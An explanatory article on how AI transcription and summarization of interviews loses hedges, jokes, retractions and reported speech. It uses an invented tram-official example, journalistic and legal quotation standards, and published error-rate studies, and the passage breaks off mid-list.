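# Preserving Tone, Hedging and Speaker Intent When Language Models Condense Interviews

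## How an interview becomes a summary with names attached

Interview summarization turns a recorded conversation into a short account of what the speakers said. Large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, now do much of this work. They condense a transcript into a paragraph or a list of points within seconds, usually with the speakers' names attached. Besides getting facts wrong, as any summary can, an interview summary can credit a speaker with a view they never held, held less firmly, or took back. Assigning to a person words or a view that they did not express or did not stand behind is called *misattribution*. Researchers have seldom tested interview summaries for it directly, and most of the evidence comes from related material such as medical notes, news articles, meetings and scripted dialogue.

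Reporters are among the main users. In Cision's *2026 State of the Media Report* (2026), 41% of 1,899 journalists and other media workers in 19 markets said they had used generative AI in the past year to transcribe or summarize interviews or other audio. Cision sells public relations services and recruited from its own databases, so its sample may not represent the profession. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveyed a broadly representative sample of 1,004 UK journalists in late 2024 and found that 49% used AI for transcription or captioning. Neither figure measures summarizing alone, because Cision's combines it with transcription and the Reuters Institute's excludes it.

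Outside journalism, the most common setting is the office meeting. In a July 2026 poll of 500 employed US adults, a third had attended work meetings with an AI notetaker present, according to KEYT's *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings*, though the law firm that commissioned the poll has an interest in the subject. Social workers in Britain also record conversations with the families they visit. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice*, reports that 85 local authorities were using one AI notetaker in 2025, and that social workers had caught false reports of suicidal ideation in the resulting documents.

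Many readers get a summary of a summary when a chatbot condenses an article that already condensed an interview. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year before, and that about a third of those users asked for summaries. Across the 27 markets where the institute asked about it, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% of people said they always or often clicked through to the original source. So more than half of the users do not regularly see the article, let alone the interview behind it.

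### The Reyes interview

Suppose that Dana Reyes, an invented official in charge of an invented tram line, gives an interview. She says four things:

1. "The line will probably open by June."
2. "And the mayor will drive the first tram himself," laughing.
3. "We are 40 million over budget. Sorry, scratch that, 14 million."
4. "My predecessor called it a vanity project."

A language model condenses the interview into one sentence:

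> Reyes said the line will open by June, the mayor will drive the first tram, the project is 40 million over budget, and it is a vanity project.

An editor who checked this summary by searching the transcript would find "open by June", "drive the first tram", "40 million over budget" and "a vanity project" in Reyes's answers, in the same order. Yet every clause misrepresents her. She called a June opening likely, but the summary presents it as settled. She was joking about the mayor, and she immediately withdrew the 40 million figure. It was her predecessor who called the tram a vanity project, and nothing in the interview shows that she agrees. Researchers call a summary *faithful* to the degree that its source supports what it says, and matching words are a poor guide to that.

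The summary could have avoided these errors without being longer. "Reyes said the line will probably open by June and is 14 million over budget, and that her predecessor called it a vanity project" is four words shorter than the bad version. It leaves out the joke, which makes room for "probably" and the mention of her predecessor.

### What Reyes said and what she stood behind

The *literal content* of a sentence is what it states when its words carry their ordinary meanings. *Speaker intent* is what the speaker meant listeners to take as her view. In most sentences of most interviews the two are the same, so a summarizer can handle much of an interview using literal content alone. They differ in Reyes's second line, which is literally a prediction about the mayor but is meant to amuse.

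*Speaker commitment* is how far a speaker vouches for the truth of something she says. It ranges from full assertion through doubt to denial. Reyes is fairly committed to June, not at all committed to the mayor at the controls, fully committed to 14 million and no longer committed to 40. In the fourth line she vouches for the fact that her predecessor said something, but leaves open whether it was true. The bad summary presents all of these as full assertions.

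A *hedge* is a word or phrase that limits how strongly a speaker stands behind a claim, such as "probably" or "I think". Linguists have studied hedges since George Lakoff argued in 1973 that the concepts of ordinary language have vague boundaries, which hedges make fuzzier or less fuzzy. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) recounts that Fraser later described hedging as a way for speakers to show how committed they are to the truth of a statement. In an interview, "probably" matters because it shows this commitment. If the trams start running in September and Reyes had said "probably", her forecast was wrong, but if she had said "will", she looks as if she broke a promise.

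Jokes and sarcasm are not meant literally, but a summary that reports them as sincere misrepresents the speaker in different ways. With a joke such as the one about the mayor, the speaker is not putting forward a view, so the summary gives her one she does not have. With sarcasm, the speaker does have a view and conveys it by saying something close to its opposite, usually with an edge. If Reyes had answered a question about delays with "Oh, we're famous for our punctuality", a literal summary would report her as praising the schedule she was mocking. Laughter is a clue to either but is not conclusive, so a careful reporter would ask whether the speaker was serious. An official could laugh while announcing that the mayor really will take the controls on opening day.

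A *retraction* withdraws something the speaker said earlier, with or without replacing it. "Scratch that" withdraws the 40 million, and "14 million" replaces it. If Reyes had said "scratch that, I don't have the number with me", the summarizer would have no figure to report. Retractions are awkward for a summarizer because the words that cancel a claim can come well after it. The gap is only two words in Reyes's case, but it could be half an hour in a long interview.

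*Reported speech* is words or views that a speaker passes on from someone else without necessarily sharing them. People do this constantly in interviews when they describe critics, colleagues or rivals, often to disagree with them. When Reyes mentions the opinion that her project is a vanity project, only the phrase "my predecessor called it" shows that the opinion is someone else's.

The last distinction is between two ways a summary can report speech. A *direct quotation* gives the person's exact words in quotation marks, while a *paraphrase* restates them in other words without the marks. The bad summary uses only paraphrase, but writers often mix the two, as in "Reyes said the tram line is a 'vanity project'." An automatic search of the transcript would find the two quoted words, but the paraphrase around them misattributes the claim to Reyes.

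### From recording to quotation

Meaning can be lost at any of several steps between the interview and the published sentence. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) describes how current meeting notetakers divide the work into steps. The paper comes from Otter.ai, which makes such a tool, and concerns simulated meetings, but the same steps apply to an interview.

**Recording.** The microphone picks up Reyes's words, her laugh and her *prosody* (the pitch, loudness, timing and stress of her speech), and no later step has more information than this recording.

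**Transcription.** Speech recognition software turns the sound into text, and a plain transcript leaves out the prosody. Unless the software marks the laugh, the line about the mayor looks just like the line about June. Software also mishears words. In one of the simulated meetings of Porada and colleagues, the name of a payments standard, "pacs.008", came out as "PAX eight". Mishearing a negative would do more harm, and The Star's *All those AI notetakers?*, a New York Times story from 2026, gives the example of "does matter" turning into "doesn't matter".

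Transcripts also differ in how much they are tidied. Porada and colleagues keep a clean written version of each simulated meeting and a separate one with the hesitations and self-corrections left in. Some tools that reporters use offer to tidy automatically. *11 free AI-powered transcription tools for journalists* (Granger, 2026) lists one whose paid plan removes silences and filler words. If an editor cuts only "Sorry, scratch that" from Reyes's third line as verbal clutter, two figures remain with no sign of which one she stands by. An editor who understands the correction will also cut the figure she withdrew, leaving "We are 14 million over budget".

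**Speaker labels.** *Diarization* automatically marks who is speaking in each part of a recording. It may label the voices only as "speaker 1" and "speaker 2", in which case a further step has to attach names. One of the two systems that Porada and colleagues tested uses OpenAI models for this work. The first transcribes the recording and separates the voices, the second compares each voice with a short sample from a known person, and the third corrects specialist terms and writes the summary. An error in the labels can attribute a whole answer to the wrong person, and the summarizing model may have only the text to detect it from.

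**Selection.** The summarizer has to decide what to keep. *AutoMeet* (2025), a study of automated minutes in car engineering, adopts a common definition of the task, which is to condense the dialogue into a shorter version that covers the salient information. But a phrase can be salient regardless of whose opinion it expresses, and "vanity project" is the most striking phrase Reyes uses. Human minute-takers use discretion when choosing what to record. The lawyers interviewed for the story in The Star worry that AI transcripts preserve jokes, offhand comments and quickly corrected statements that people would rarely write down.

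Long interviews add a complication, because a model may not take in the whole transcript at once. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, used language models to summarize what guests had said on a long-form podcast. One model cut each transcript into large segments by topic. Two others summarized the guest's views segment by segment and combined the results, and the first model then produced a final synthesis. The models were instructed to preserve the speaker's original tone and reasoning and to leave out the host's side. Leaving out the host makes sense when studying the guest's opinions, but it removes the questions the guest was answering. Cutting by topic can also put a figure and its correction in different segments if the guest returned to the subject later.

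A language model writes a summary one word or word fragment at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of its instructions, the transcript and what it has written so far. It composes new sentences in the even, expository style of the summaries it learned from, rather than copying them from the transcript. When the summary must be brief, the model tends to drop small words such as "probably", because the sentence stays grammatical and on topic without them, whereas "line", "June" and "40 million" establish what the sentence is about.

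Some evidence of this comes from outside interviews. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) compared transcripts of 74 Japanese medical videos with summaries by a small, older language model. Conversational hedges, the Japanese counterparts of "maybe" and "I feel that", made up a smaller share of the words in the summaries. The share of formal hedges, such as "it is considered that", rose, but not enough to offset the loss. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, which suggests that the model removed signs of the speaker's attitude in general and did not simply make everyone sound surer.

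*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) examines products that condense conversations into stored notes for AI assistants. Two of them rewrote a tentative remark as fact in all ten constructed cases, while a store that kept each turn word for word never did. The comparison shows that the hedging was lost in the rewriting, but the rate does not carry over to interviews because stored notes are shorter and blunter than a news summary.

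**Attribution.** The summary now has to connect statements to people, which developers usually handle with an instruction. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two competitions in transcribing distant speech, includes a prompt that asks for a summary of about 200 words and requires the model to maintain speaker attributions, "clearly indicating who said what". This instruction helps prevent mixed-up speakers, but it does less for Reyes's fourth line, because Reyes did say the words "vanity project". A model can correctly identify who spoke and still get wrong whose view it was. A single prompt often covers selection, compression and attribution, so nobody sees an intermediate draft in which to catch the mistake.

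**Quotation.** Finally, a model or a writer decides which words go inside quotation marks. Journalism and the law each have their own rules for this choice. Current tools make it easy to choose quotes without going back to the recording. Otter.ai, for instance, can pass transcripts straight to Claude or ChatGPT, as Granger notes, and a reporter can then ask the chatbot for the best quotes. If the chatbot draws on a summary or rewords the transcript, it can put "the line will open by June" in quotation marks even though Reyes never spoke that sentence.

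## What journalism and law require of a quotation

Journalists and judges disagree about how exact the words inside quotation marks have to be. Under the strictest standard, a writer may use only the speaker's words, in their original order, and must mark any cut. A looser standard lets the writer fix grammatical slips and remove fillers such as "um". Other standards allow changes in wording as long as the quotation conveys what the speaker meant. Each standard can also be used to judge a summary that attributes claims to a named speaker.

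### Exact words, cleaned-up words and meaning

Strict verbatim quotation gives readers the evidence instead of the writer's interpretation of it, so they can judge the speaker for themselves. It is also easy to enforce, because anyone with the recording can check the quotation against it, and software can run a *verbatim check*, an automatic test of whether a quotation appears word for word in the transcript. Justice White answered the objection that people ramble and that a writer working from notes cannot reproduce every word. In his partial dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc., et al* (1991), a libel case discussed below, he argued that a writer who is unsure of the words can report the substance without quotation marks, and that readers then know they are relying on the writer.

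The Reyes interview shows how little this standard covers. "The mayor will drive the first tram himself" and "We are 40 million over budget" would both pass a verbatim check, yet both mislead. The first leaves out the laugh that showed she was joking, and the second leaves out her next sentence, which changes the meaning of the budget figure. A longer quotation would fix the second problem but not the first.

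The case for light cleaning is that readers notice an "um" or a verb that does not agree with its subject, while listeners barely do, so a quotation that keeps every stumble can make a fluent speaker look foolish. According to a column about Masson in the New York Law Journal, most journalists change quotes much of the time and mean no harm by it. It can be difficult to decide whose quotes to clean up. On the Canadian Journalism Foundation's site, a former Newfoundland correspondent for the Canadian Press news agency recalls wondering why a reporter who tidied a premier's slip should not do the same for a fisherman.

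Reyes's joke is grammatical and contains no fillers, so cleaning leaves it as misleading as before. In her budget answer, an editor could still cut "Sorry, scratch that" as clutter. An editor could also wrongly cut a hedge, because "I think" in casual speech is sometimes a filler and sometimes a real limit on the claim. Light cleaning is therefore safe only if the editor understands the sentence first.

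A standard of fidelity to meaning puts that understanding first. Most readers want to know what a person thinks, and speakers who complain about a report usually object that it misrepresented them, not that it dropped a word. This standard rules out quoting the withdrawn 40 million as Reyes's figure. It also applies to paraphrase, which rules about exact wording don't cover, even though it makes up most of a typical summary. "Reyes expects the line to open by June" is a fair report under this standard. The summarizer must attribute the "vanity project" remark to her predecessor, and must either label the joke as a joke or leave it out.

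The standard's weakness is that it would also let a writer put "We are 14 million over budget" in quotation marks, although Reyes never spoke that sentence. That invention is harmless, but a writer who has misunderstood a speaker feels just as sure of having kept the meaning, and readers who see quotation marks won't know that the writer interpreted anything. An attributed summary therefore needs to use the speaker's exact words inside quotation marks and keep the speaker's meaning throughout, including in the choice of what to quote.

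### Newsroom rules

The news agency Reuters comes close to that combination. Its *Standards & Values* calls quotes "sacrosanct" and lets journalists alter them only by deleting a redundant word or clause, and only if the sense stays the same. Quotes must also represent what the speaker is saying, and reporters must give the context and describe body language, such as a smile or a wink, that may affect the sense. A Reuters reporter who quoted Reyes on the mayor would presumably have to mention that she laughed. The agency generally prefers paraphrasing inelegant phrases to cleaning them up, but it concedes that correcting a grammatical error may be valid, which is hard to reconcile with its ban on alterations.

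Reuters also allows its journalists to check a quote with a source, but they should not give the source a chance to retract it or materially alter it to the source's advantage. This does not cover Reyes's correction, because she made it during the interview and it is part of what she said. The rule would apply if she called the next day and asked the reporter to remove the budget figure.

The Associated Press (AP) is stricter about grammar. Its stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, bars writers from altering quotations even to correct minor errors, the Canadian Journalism Foundation reports. Writers may replace a casual slip of the tongue with an ellipsis, but only with extreme caution. For audio, staff need a manager's permission to shorten a news subject's overly long pauses, under the rules in the AP's *Telling the Story*.

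The Canadian Press has been more lenient. According to the STU Writing Centre's *Using Sources in Journalism*, a university handout adapted from the agency's 2013 stylebook, writers may correct slips of grammar and remove fillers. If they did not record a remark, they should paraphrase it rather than quote it from memory. A language model that picks quotes from its own summary is much like a reporter without a recording, since it has the gist of the answer but not the exact words.

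An ellipsis shows readers that the writer cut something, but writers need one only in certain places. The journalism institute Poynter (2026) advises against one at the start of a quotation, since readers do not expect the entire speech. A writer can therefore drop a hedge without showing the cut by starting the quotation after it. If a speaker says the line "will probably open by June", a writer who reports that it "will ... open by June" shows that something is missing, but one who reports that it will "open by June" does not. Poynter adds that in AP style an ellipsis usually means deletion, not hesitation. So if a transcript uses dots for pauses and a model copies them into a quotation, readers may suspect cuts that nobody made.

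Square brackets let a writer insert words the speaker did not use, often to explain a pronoun. Columbia Journalism Review recommends putting the explanation outside the quotation marks instead. In its example, a baseball player says of his teammate Jeter that he "didn't forget who helped him". A writer who names Jeter before the quotation begins does not need a bracket.

### Two disputes over human quotations

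In 2024, Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of exaggerated claims about AI, objected to four bracketed words in a BBC article's quotation of her. The journalist had interviewed her about people who use chatbots to generate recipes, and the article quoted her as saying that "you have to have a well-defined research question [to give the AI]" to benefit. Bender (2024) explains in *Correcting the Record* that she had meant the question a scientist or engineer would pursue when designing a recipe generator. The inserted words change it to a question that a user types into a finished product.

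The article also reported that Bender "does concede" that more sophisticated AI may help with recipes in future. She replied that she had not conceded this and does not describe these systems as AI. The verb made her sound like a sceptic admitting a point. This is only Bender's account, and she does not publish a recording. Still, the brackets show that a journalist or editor supplied the words inside them, and she does not dispute the quoted words around them. A verbatim check that skipped bracketed text would have passed the quotation.

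In July 2019, a social media meme transcribed a short passage from an hour-long radio interview with US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Snopes' *Is This a Transcript from a Radio Interview with U.S. Rep. Ocasio-Cortez?* (2019) found that the meme reflected the words she spoke, but made her look almost incoherent because it left out the punctuation, the context and the discussion just before the passage. She had been explaining that she turned down a seat on a House climate committee because it had not met standards she had asked for, such as seating only members who did not take fossil fuel money.

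Snopes then published its own version of the passage, adding punctuation to match the way she spoke and brackets for things that listeners already knew, such as "[that I advocated for]" after "standards". This version departed further from her literal words but came closer to her meaning. Snopes's brackets could have been as wrong as the BBC's, but they were based on what she had said earlier in the same interview, where anyone could check them. According to Bender, the BBC's bracket came from the journalist's own idea of how AI works.

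### *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*

Bender could publish a correction, but whether a misquoted public figure in the United States can also win damages depends largely on the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Masson*. Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, was projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives until its board dismissed him in 1981, soon after he lectured on his theories about Freud. Janet Malcolm interviewed him at length for a two-part article in *The New Yorker*, which became a book. The portrait was unflattering, and much of it consisted of long quotations from Masson, who sued for libel.

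The Supreme Court considered six passages, none of which appeared in identical form in more than 40 hours of tape. Malcolm said that some of the conversations were not recorded and that she had typed up her notes of them. Masson denied making the statements. The lower courts had ruled against him without a trial, so the justices had to accept his account as true except where the tapes contradicted it.

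As a public figure, Masson had to prove that Malcolm knew the quotations were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. The Court held that a deliberate alteration amounts to knowing falsehood only if it "results in a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". It rejected Masson's argument that knowingly printing words he had not used was enough, apart from corrections of grammar or syntax.

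Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, gave practical reasons. Reporters who work from notes have to reconstruct sentences, knowing that some of the words will differ. Even with a tape, somebody must add punctuation and make rambling remarks intelligible. An altered quotation can be truer to the speaker than an exact one, as when a journalist corrects a name the speaker has obviously confused with another. The majority also saw no way to separate cleaning up from other changes except by considering what the sentence conveys to a reasonable reader. Kennedy added that an exact quotation out of context can distort meaning, as it would with Reyes's joke.

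The Court then compared the six passages with the tapes.

| What Malcolm printed | What Masson said on tape | Could a jury find a material change? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior colleagues treated him like an "intellectual gigolo" | They thought him "much too junior" to be seen with | Yes |
| He would have made Freud's house a place of "sex, women, fun" | Freud's library was priceless; elsewhere, he and another analyst would have great parties there | Yes, though a closer question |
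| He took the middle name Moussaieff because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it" | No |
| He called psychoanalysis sterile in a lecture and did not know why | He said it because he really believed it | Yes |
| Analysts would call him the greatest analyst after Freud | Analysis "stands or falls with me now" | Yes |
| Urged to keep silent because it was honorable, he was "the wrong man" | The plea also offered him a way to save face and perhaps a return to his job | Yes |

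The lecture remark is an error of speaker commitment, since Masson stood by his claim and the printed quotation had him disown it. The "wrong man" passage most resembles machine summarization. Most of its words were Masson's own, but Malcolm had cut part of the plea he was answering, which changed what he was refusing. The Court also considered tone, and found nothing on the tapes as arrogant as the passage about the greatest analyst.

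White would have let a jury consider all six passages. He complained that under the majority's test, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". But the majority rejected a still looser test from the lower court, which would have protected any altered quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker had said. Kennedy reasoned that quotation marks show the writer is not interpreting, so the writer cannot use that defense.

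The excuse can still work for paraphrase. Kennedy cited *Time, Inc. v. Pape*, a 1971 case about a magazine's summary of a government report on police brutality. The magazine left out the report's warning that one account consisted of allegations from a civil complaint, but the Court still overturned the libel judgment against the magazine. The bad summary of Reyes similarly drops "my predecessor called it". Her wording was much less ambiguous than the report's, so the comparison is limited, but American libel law clearly allows paraphrases that a careful editor would reject.

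Masson lost in the end. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a jury at a second trial found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but did not find the recklessness that libel required. That requirement becomes harder to apply when a language model composes the quotation, because the reporter may not know that it differs from the tape, and negligence alone is not enough. The Court counted it against Malcolm that she had the tapes and no tight deadline. A reporter with a searchable transcript could check a quotation even more easily, and a court would have to decide whether failing to do so was reckless or merely careless.

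### What AI developers ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company's models should behave, includes a rule that a model transforming text, for example by translating or reformatting it, should not change anything the user did not ask it to change (OpenAI, 2025). Elsewhere, OpenAI counts summarizing as a transformation. A summary has to change the text, but a user who asks for a shorter version has not asked for the claims to sound more certain, so dropping "probably" arguably breaks the rule.

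In one of OpenAI's examples, a model asked only to annotate code that contains a bug should leave the bug in place and, in a chat, also point it out. By analogy, if Reyes gave a wrong date in her interview, the model should report the date she gave and tell the user about the error, not silently correct it.

OpenAI also tells its models not to mislead users or third parties, whether by intentionally saying something untrue or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Most misquotations in summaries are probably not deliberate, so a separate rule against factual errors fits them better. Under that rule, the model should leave out an inessential detail if it is unsure of it, which would be a sensible way to treat the joke about the mayor. The *Model Spec* also has a good deal about uncertainty, but it covers how sure the model is, while a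 summarizer has to convey how sure Reyes was.

None of these rules deals specifically with words attributed to real people, or with when a model may use quotation marks. OpenAI requires models to respect creators' rights, for example by declining to reproduce a song's full lyrics, but it sets no word limit for quotations. It revised the document on August 18, 2026, but the main changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters, such as teenage users and questions with false premises.

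These documents describe how models are meant to behave, and a newsroom cannot assume that its tools behave that way. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. Anthropic notes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for its Claude models, that some of its models for specialized uses do not fully fit it.

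## Establishing who said what, and whose view it was

Rules about quotation only work if the writer knows who spoke, and an automatic transcript can be wrong about that. The software may get words wrong, add words nobody said, or attribute words to the wrong speaker. Even when the transcript is correct, a summarizer can attribute a view to a speaker who was only reporting someone else's, posing a hypothetical, or playing devil's advocate.

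### Misheard and invented words

Speech recognition software converts a recording into a numerical description of its sounds and predicts the text that fits them. Researchers usually score it by *word error rate*, the number of words it substituted, left out or added, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses this rate to compare 86 systems.

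The error rate depends heavily on the recording. On LibriSpeech-clean, a standard set of audiobook readings, the gains listed in the *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) imply an error rate of about 1.2%. On spoken presentations in English, OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 got about 8% of words wrong in *The Spoken Wikipedia Presentation Corpus* (2026). Meetings are much harder. In *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) tested commercial services on 129 office meetings, each recorded with one distant microphone. Word error rates ranged from 30% for ElevenLabs to 39% for OpenAI. The study comes from Foyer, which included its own system in the comparison. About 30% of the speech in these meetings overlaps, and a transcript can score worse just because it lists simultaneous remarks in a different order. A two-person interview with a good microphone is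 probably closer to a presentation, but none of these tests used one.

Word error rate also weights all words equally. At 2%, a 5,000-word interview would have about 100 errors. Most might be harmless, but one could change a "not", a "probably" or a number. Reyes's budget answer is especially risky because "fourteen" and "forty" sound similar. If the software transcribed both as "forty", the transcript would read "We are 40 million over budget. Sorry, scratch that, 40 million" and omit the figure she stands by.

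Transcription software can also write sentences that nobody spoke. One part of Whisper turns the sound into numbers, and another writes the text piece by piece, based on those numbers and the text so far. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) explains that the second part can assign a high probability to a fluent sentence even when the recording contains little or no speech.

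In an early measurement from 2024, researchers used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for studying the language disorder aphasia. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these invented passages, 38% were harmful, for example because they were violent or implied false authority.

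Newer software still has this fault. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer recognizers wrote text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise, while a model trained to account for uncertain sound did so for 4.5%. Rates from noise-only files do not show how often recognizers invent text in interviews, where it is likely to happen during pauses, coughs and background noise. In an interview, the software also labels speakers, so it will attribute an invented sentence to one of them.

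A tool could flag doubtful passages for a reporter to replay. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to detect invented text in transcripts of real speech. The best single method examined Whisper's internal states and does not need a correct transcript for comparison.

### Wrong speaker labels

*Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps that diarization software often follows. The software finds the parts of the recording that contain speech, cuts them into segments, and turns each segment into a list of numbers that characterizes the voice. It then groups segments with similar numbers and treats each group as one speaker. Other systems train a single network to judge who is talking at each moment, and some combine the two approaches.

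*Diarization error rate* is the total time during which the software missed speech, detected speech that was not there, or chose the wrong speaker, divided by the total speaking time. Lanzendörfer and colleagues tested five systems on 196.6 hours of audio in five languages. The best, a commercial service from PyannoteAI based on its Precision-2 model, had an error rate of 11.2% overall and 6.6% in English. But Precision-2 had an error rate of 17.6% across 22 Indian languages in *Anuvani-Diarization* (2026), and 25.4% on the office meetings that Vispute and colleagues used. They also scored more strictly, counting small timing errors where one speaker stops and another starts. A reporter can therefore learn little from a single advertised accuracy figure.

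Missed speech accounts for more of the diarization error than confusion between speakers. Lanzendörfer and colleagues found gaps that lasted about a third of a second on average and mostly fell at the edges of longer segments. That is long enough to lose a short word if the software diarizes first and transcribes only the segments it found. Those edges often contain hedges, such as "I think" at the start of an answer or "I guess" at the end.

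Models confuse speakers more as the number of voices grows. Some general-purpose models can now transcribe a recording and label who is speaking in one step. *Omnilingual-MsASR* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested leading ones on videos in six languages, not including English. When there were two speakers, the models assigned 9.1% of speaking time to the wrong person, which is more than five minutes in an hour of conversation. The error rose to 25.6% when there were seven or more speakers. Giving the models the video as well as the audio did not help them tell people apart.

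A small model built for the task beat nearly all of the general models, although the researchers had used it to draft the correct answers, which may favour it. *Who Spoke What When?* (2026) also found that a general model, Gemini 3.0, performed much worse than specialized systems.

A system can recognize words well and still label speakers poorly. In the tests by Vispute and colleagues, ElevenLabs and Deepgram had word error rates of 30% and 32%. When the researchers also required each word to be under the right speaker, the rates rose to 34% and 55%. The two scores use different methods of matching words, so the increase is only a rough estimate of how many words were credited to the wrong speaker.

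Overlapping speech is especially hard to attribute. ElevenLabs, AssemblyAI and Deepgram attach one speaker to each word, and their output does not show where two people talk at once. If Reyes says "no, no" while the interviewer is still finishing "so it's a vanity project", her objection could disappear or end up under the interviewer's name. Foyer's system tries to separate the voices before transcribing them. On 20 meetings, its combined error rate for words and speakers was 34%, compared with 43% when it transcribed the voices without separating them and 55% when it left out the overlaps.

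Rapid exchanges can lead software to credit words to the wrong speaker even when no one talks over anyone else. He, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback*, give an example from a recorded meeting. One person offered to explain something, a second said "yeah", a third asked about some computer code, and the first replied. Google's software merged these turns into one passage, and the voice-matching step credited all of it to the person who had said only "yeah". In an interview, the same fault could turn "Isn't this a vanity project?" into part of Reyes's answer.

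The same person can also get different labels in different recordings, which matters to a reporter who interviews someone several times. The office meetings involved 12 people in total. OpenAI's transcriber combined with a separate voice-recognition service produced 71 identities for them, while ElevenLabs combined with the same service produced 14 to 16.

### What a clean transcript leaves out

A *full* transcript keeps the fillers, false starts, laughter and long pauses that a *clean* transcript leaves out. The table shows how cleaning could affect a longer version of the Reyes interview.

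| Full transcript | Clean transcript | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asked if she trusts the contractor: "[long pause] Um, yes." | "Yes." | She hesitated |
| "The mayor will drive the first tram himself. [laughs]" | "The mayor will drive the first tram himself." | She may have been joking |
| "It'll be, it should be open by June." | "It should be open by June." | She began a firmer claim and backed away from it |
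| "And he was like, this is a vanity project." | "This is a vanity project." | She was quoting someone |

None of these signs is conclusive, since people also pause to remember a date and laugh because they are nervous. But a summarizer that receives only the clean version cannot use them. The edit in the last row does the most damage. "Like" is often a filler, but here it introduces a quotation. Once an editor deletes it, "and he was" looks like a false start and gets deleted too, so the predecessor's opinion is attributed to Reyes.

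Published error rates may not reflect these losses. Vispute and colleagues standardized the correct transcripts before scoring, which reduced them from 218,825 words to 188,036. Such standardization typically removes fillers, so omitting them would not raise the software's error rate.

A newsroom can keep both versions, giving the full transcript to the summarizer and the clean one to human readers. The summarizer then has to handle words that speakers took back, and it still has no record of their tone of voice unless it also receives the audio.

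### Right speaker, wrong view

Even if every word and label in the transcript is correct, the summarizer must work out who each "I", "you" and "my" refers to before it can turn the conversation into a third-person account. The simplest mistake is to swap the speakers. In an example from *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), a person tells an AI assistant that a recipe sounds yummy, and the summary reports that the assistant found it yummy.

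An interviewer's questions can cause subtler errors because they often contain claims. Suppose the interviewer asks, "After such a badly planned start, what would you do differently?" and Reyes replies, "I'd build the depot first." A summarizer might write that Reyes called the start badly planned, although she answered without accepting that premise. But the summarizer can't ignore the questions. If the interviewer asks, "Was the start badly planned?" and Reyes says, "Yes, it was", the view is hers even though the interviewer supplied the words. A claim in a question counts as her view only if she accepted it, and a model can't determine that from notes that omit the questions.

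A summary of Reyes's remark about her predecessor has to attribute the "vanity project" opinion to him, and the verb matters too. "Reyes acknowledged that her predecessor called it a vanity project" attributes the opinion correctly but suggests that she was conceding the point, much like the "does concede" that Bender objected to. If Reyes had added "and he was right", the view would be hers as well, and a summary that mentioned only the predecessor's view would leave out her agreement.

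In hypothetical speech, a speaker describes a situation without claiming it is real. Reyes might say, "Say we cancel the line tomorrow. We've wasted 200 million and have nothing to show for it." On its own, the second sentence looks like a confession. Playing devil's advocate creates the same risk over a longer stretch. If Reyes says, "Let me argue the other side", then argues for buses for a minute, most of those sentences will be plain assertions with no sign that she disagrees. A summarizer that cuts the transcript into segments may separate them from the opening sentence, which shows that the argument isn't her own view.

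### How often summaries confuse speakers

Ramnath and colleagues checked for some of these errors by hand. They took 200 conversations of at least four turns from a public Anthropic dataset and had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, summarize each in a paragraph. Two experienced annotators checked each summary for ten types of error. The researchers settled disagreements and discarded eight poor-quality examples, leaving 192.

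The annotators found a misidentified speaker, turns in the wrong order, or both in 24% of the summaries, so at most 24% had a misidentified speaker. Another error, *viewpoint distortion*, appeared in 20.8%. This error occurs when a summary presents a speaker's claim as fact. For example, a summary of the Reyes interview would do this if it stated that "the line is 14 million over budget" without mentioning her. Ramnath and colleagues consider this acceptable when little is at stake, but when an official is interviewed about her own project, readers need to know that the figure comes from her.

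These rates may not carry over to interviews, because each dialogue is between a human and an AI assistant. Each has only two speakers, labeled "Human" and "Assistant", who take turns in writing, so there are no interruptions or transcription errors. Interview guests also talk far more about what other people think. None of the ten error types specifically covers reported or hypothetical speech, so the study does not show how often a summarizer would make the mistake about Reyes's predecessor. The study also used an older model as its summarizer, and current ones may do better.

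The researchers also tested four *LLM judges*, language models that grade another model's output. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to summaries with and without the error, so guessing scores 50%. On speaker misattribution, the judges scored from 59% for Qwen2.5-32B to 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5 at 71%. On viewpoint distortion, GPT-5 reached 78%, but the others scored 58% or lower. A newsroom that relied on one of these judges would miss many errors or get many false alarms.

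### Letting speakers correct the record

The people in a conversation know what they said, and He and colleagues built a system that lets them correct speaker labels while a meeting is still going on. It works as follows:

1. Each participant gives a name and a few seconds of speech as a voice sample.
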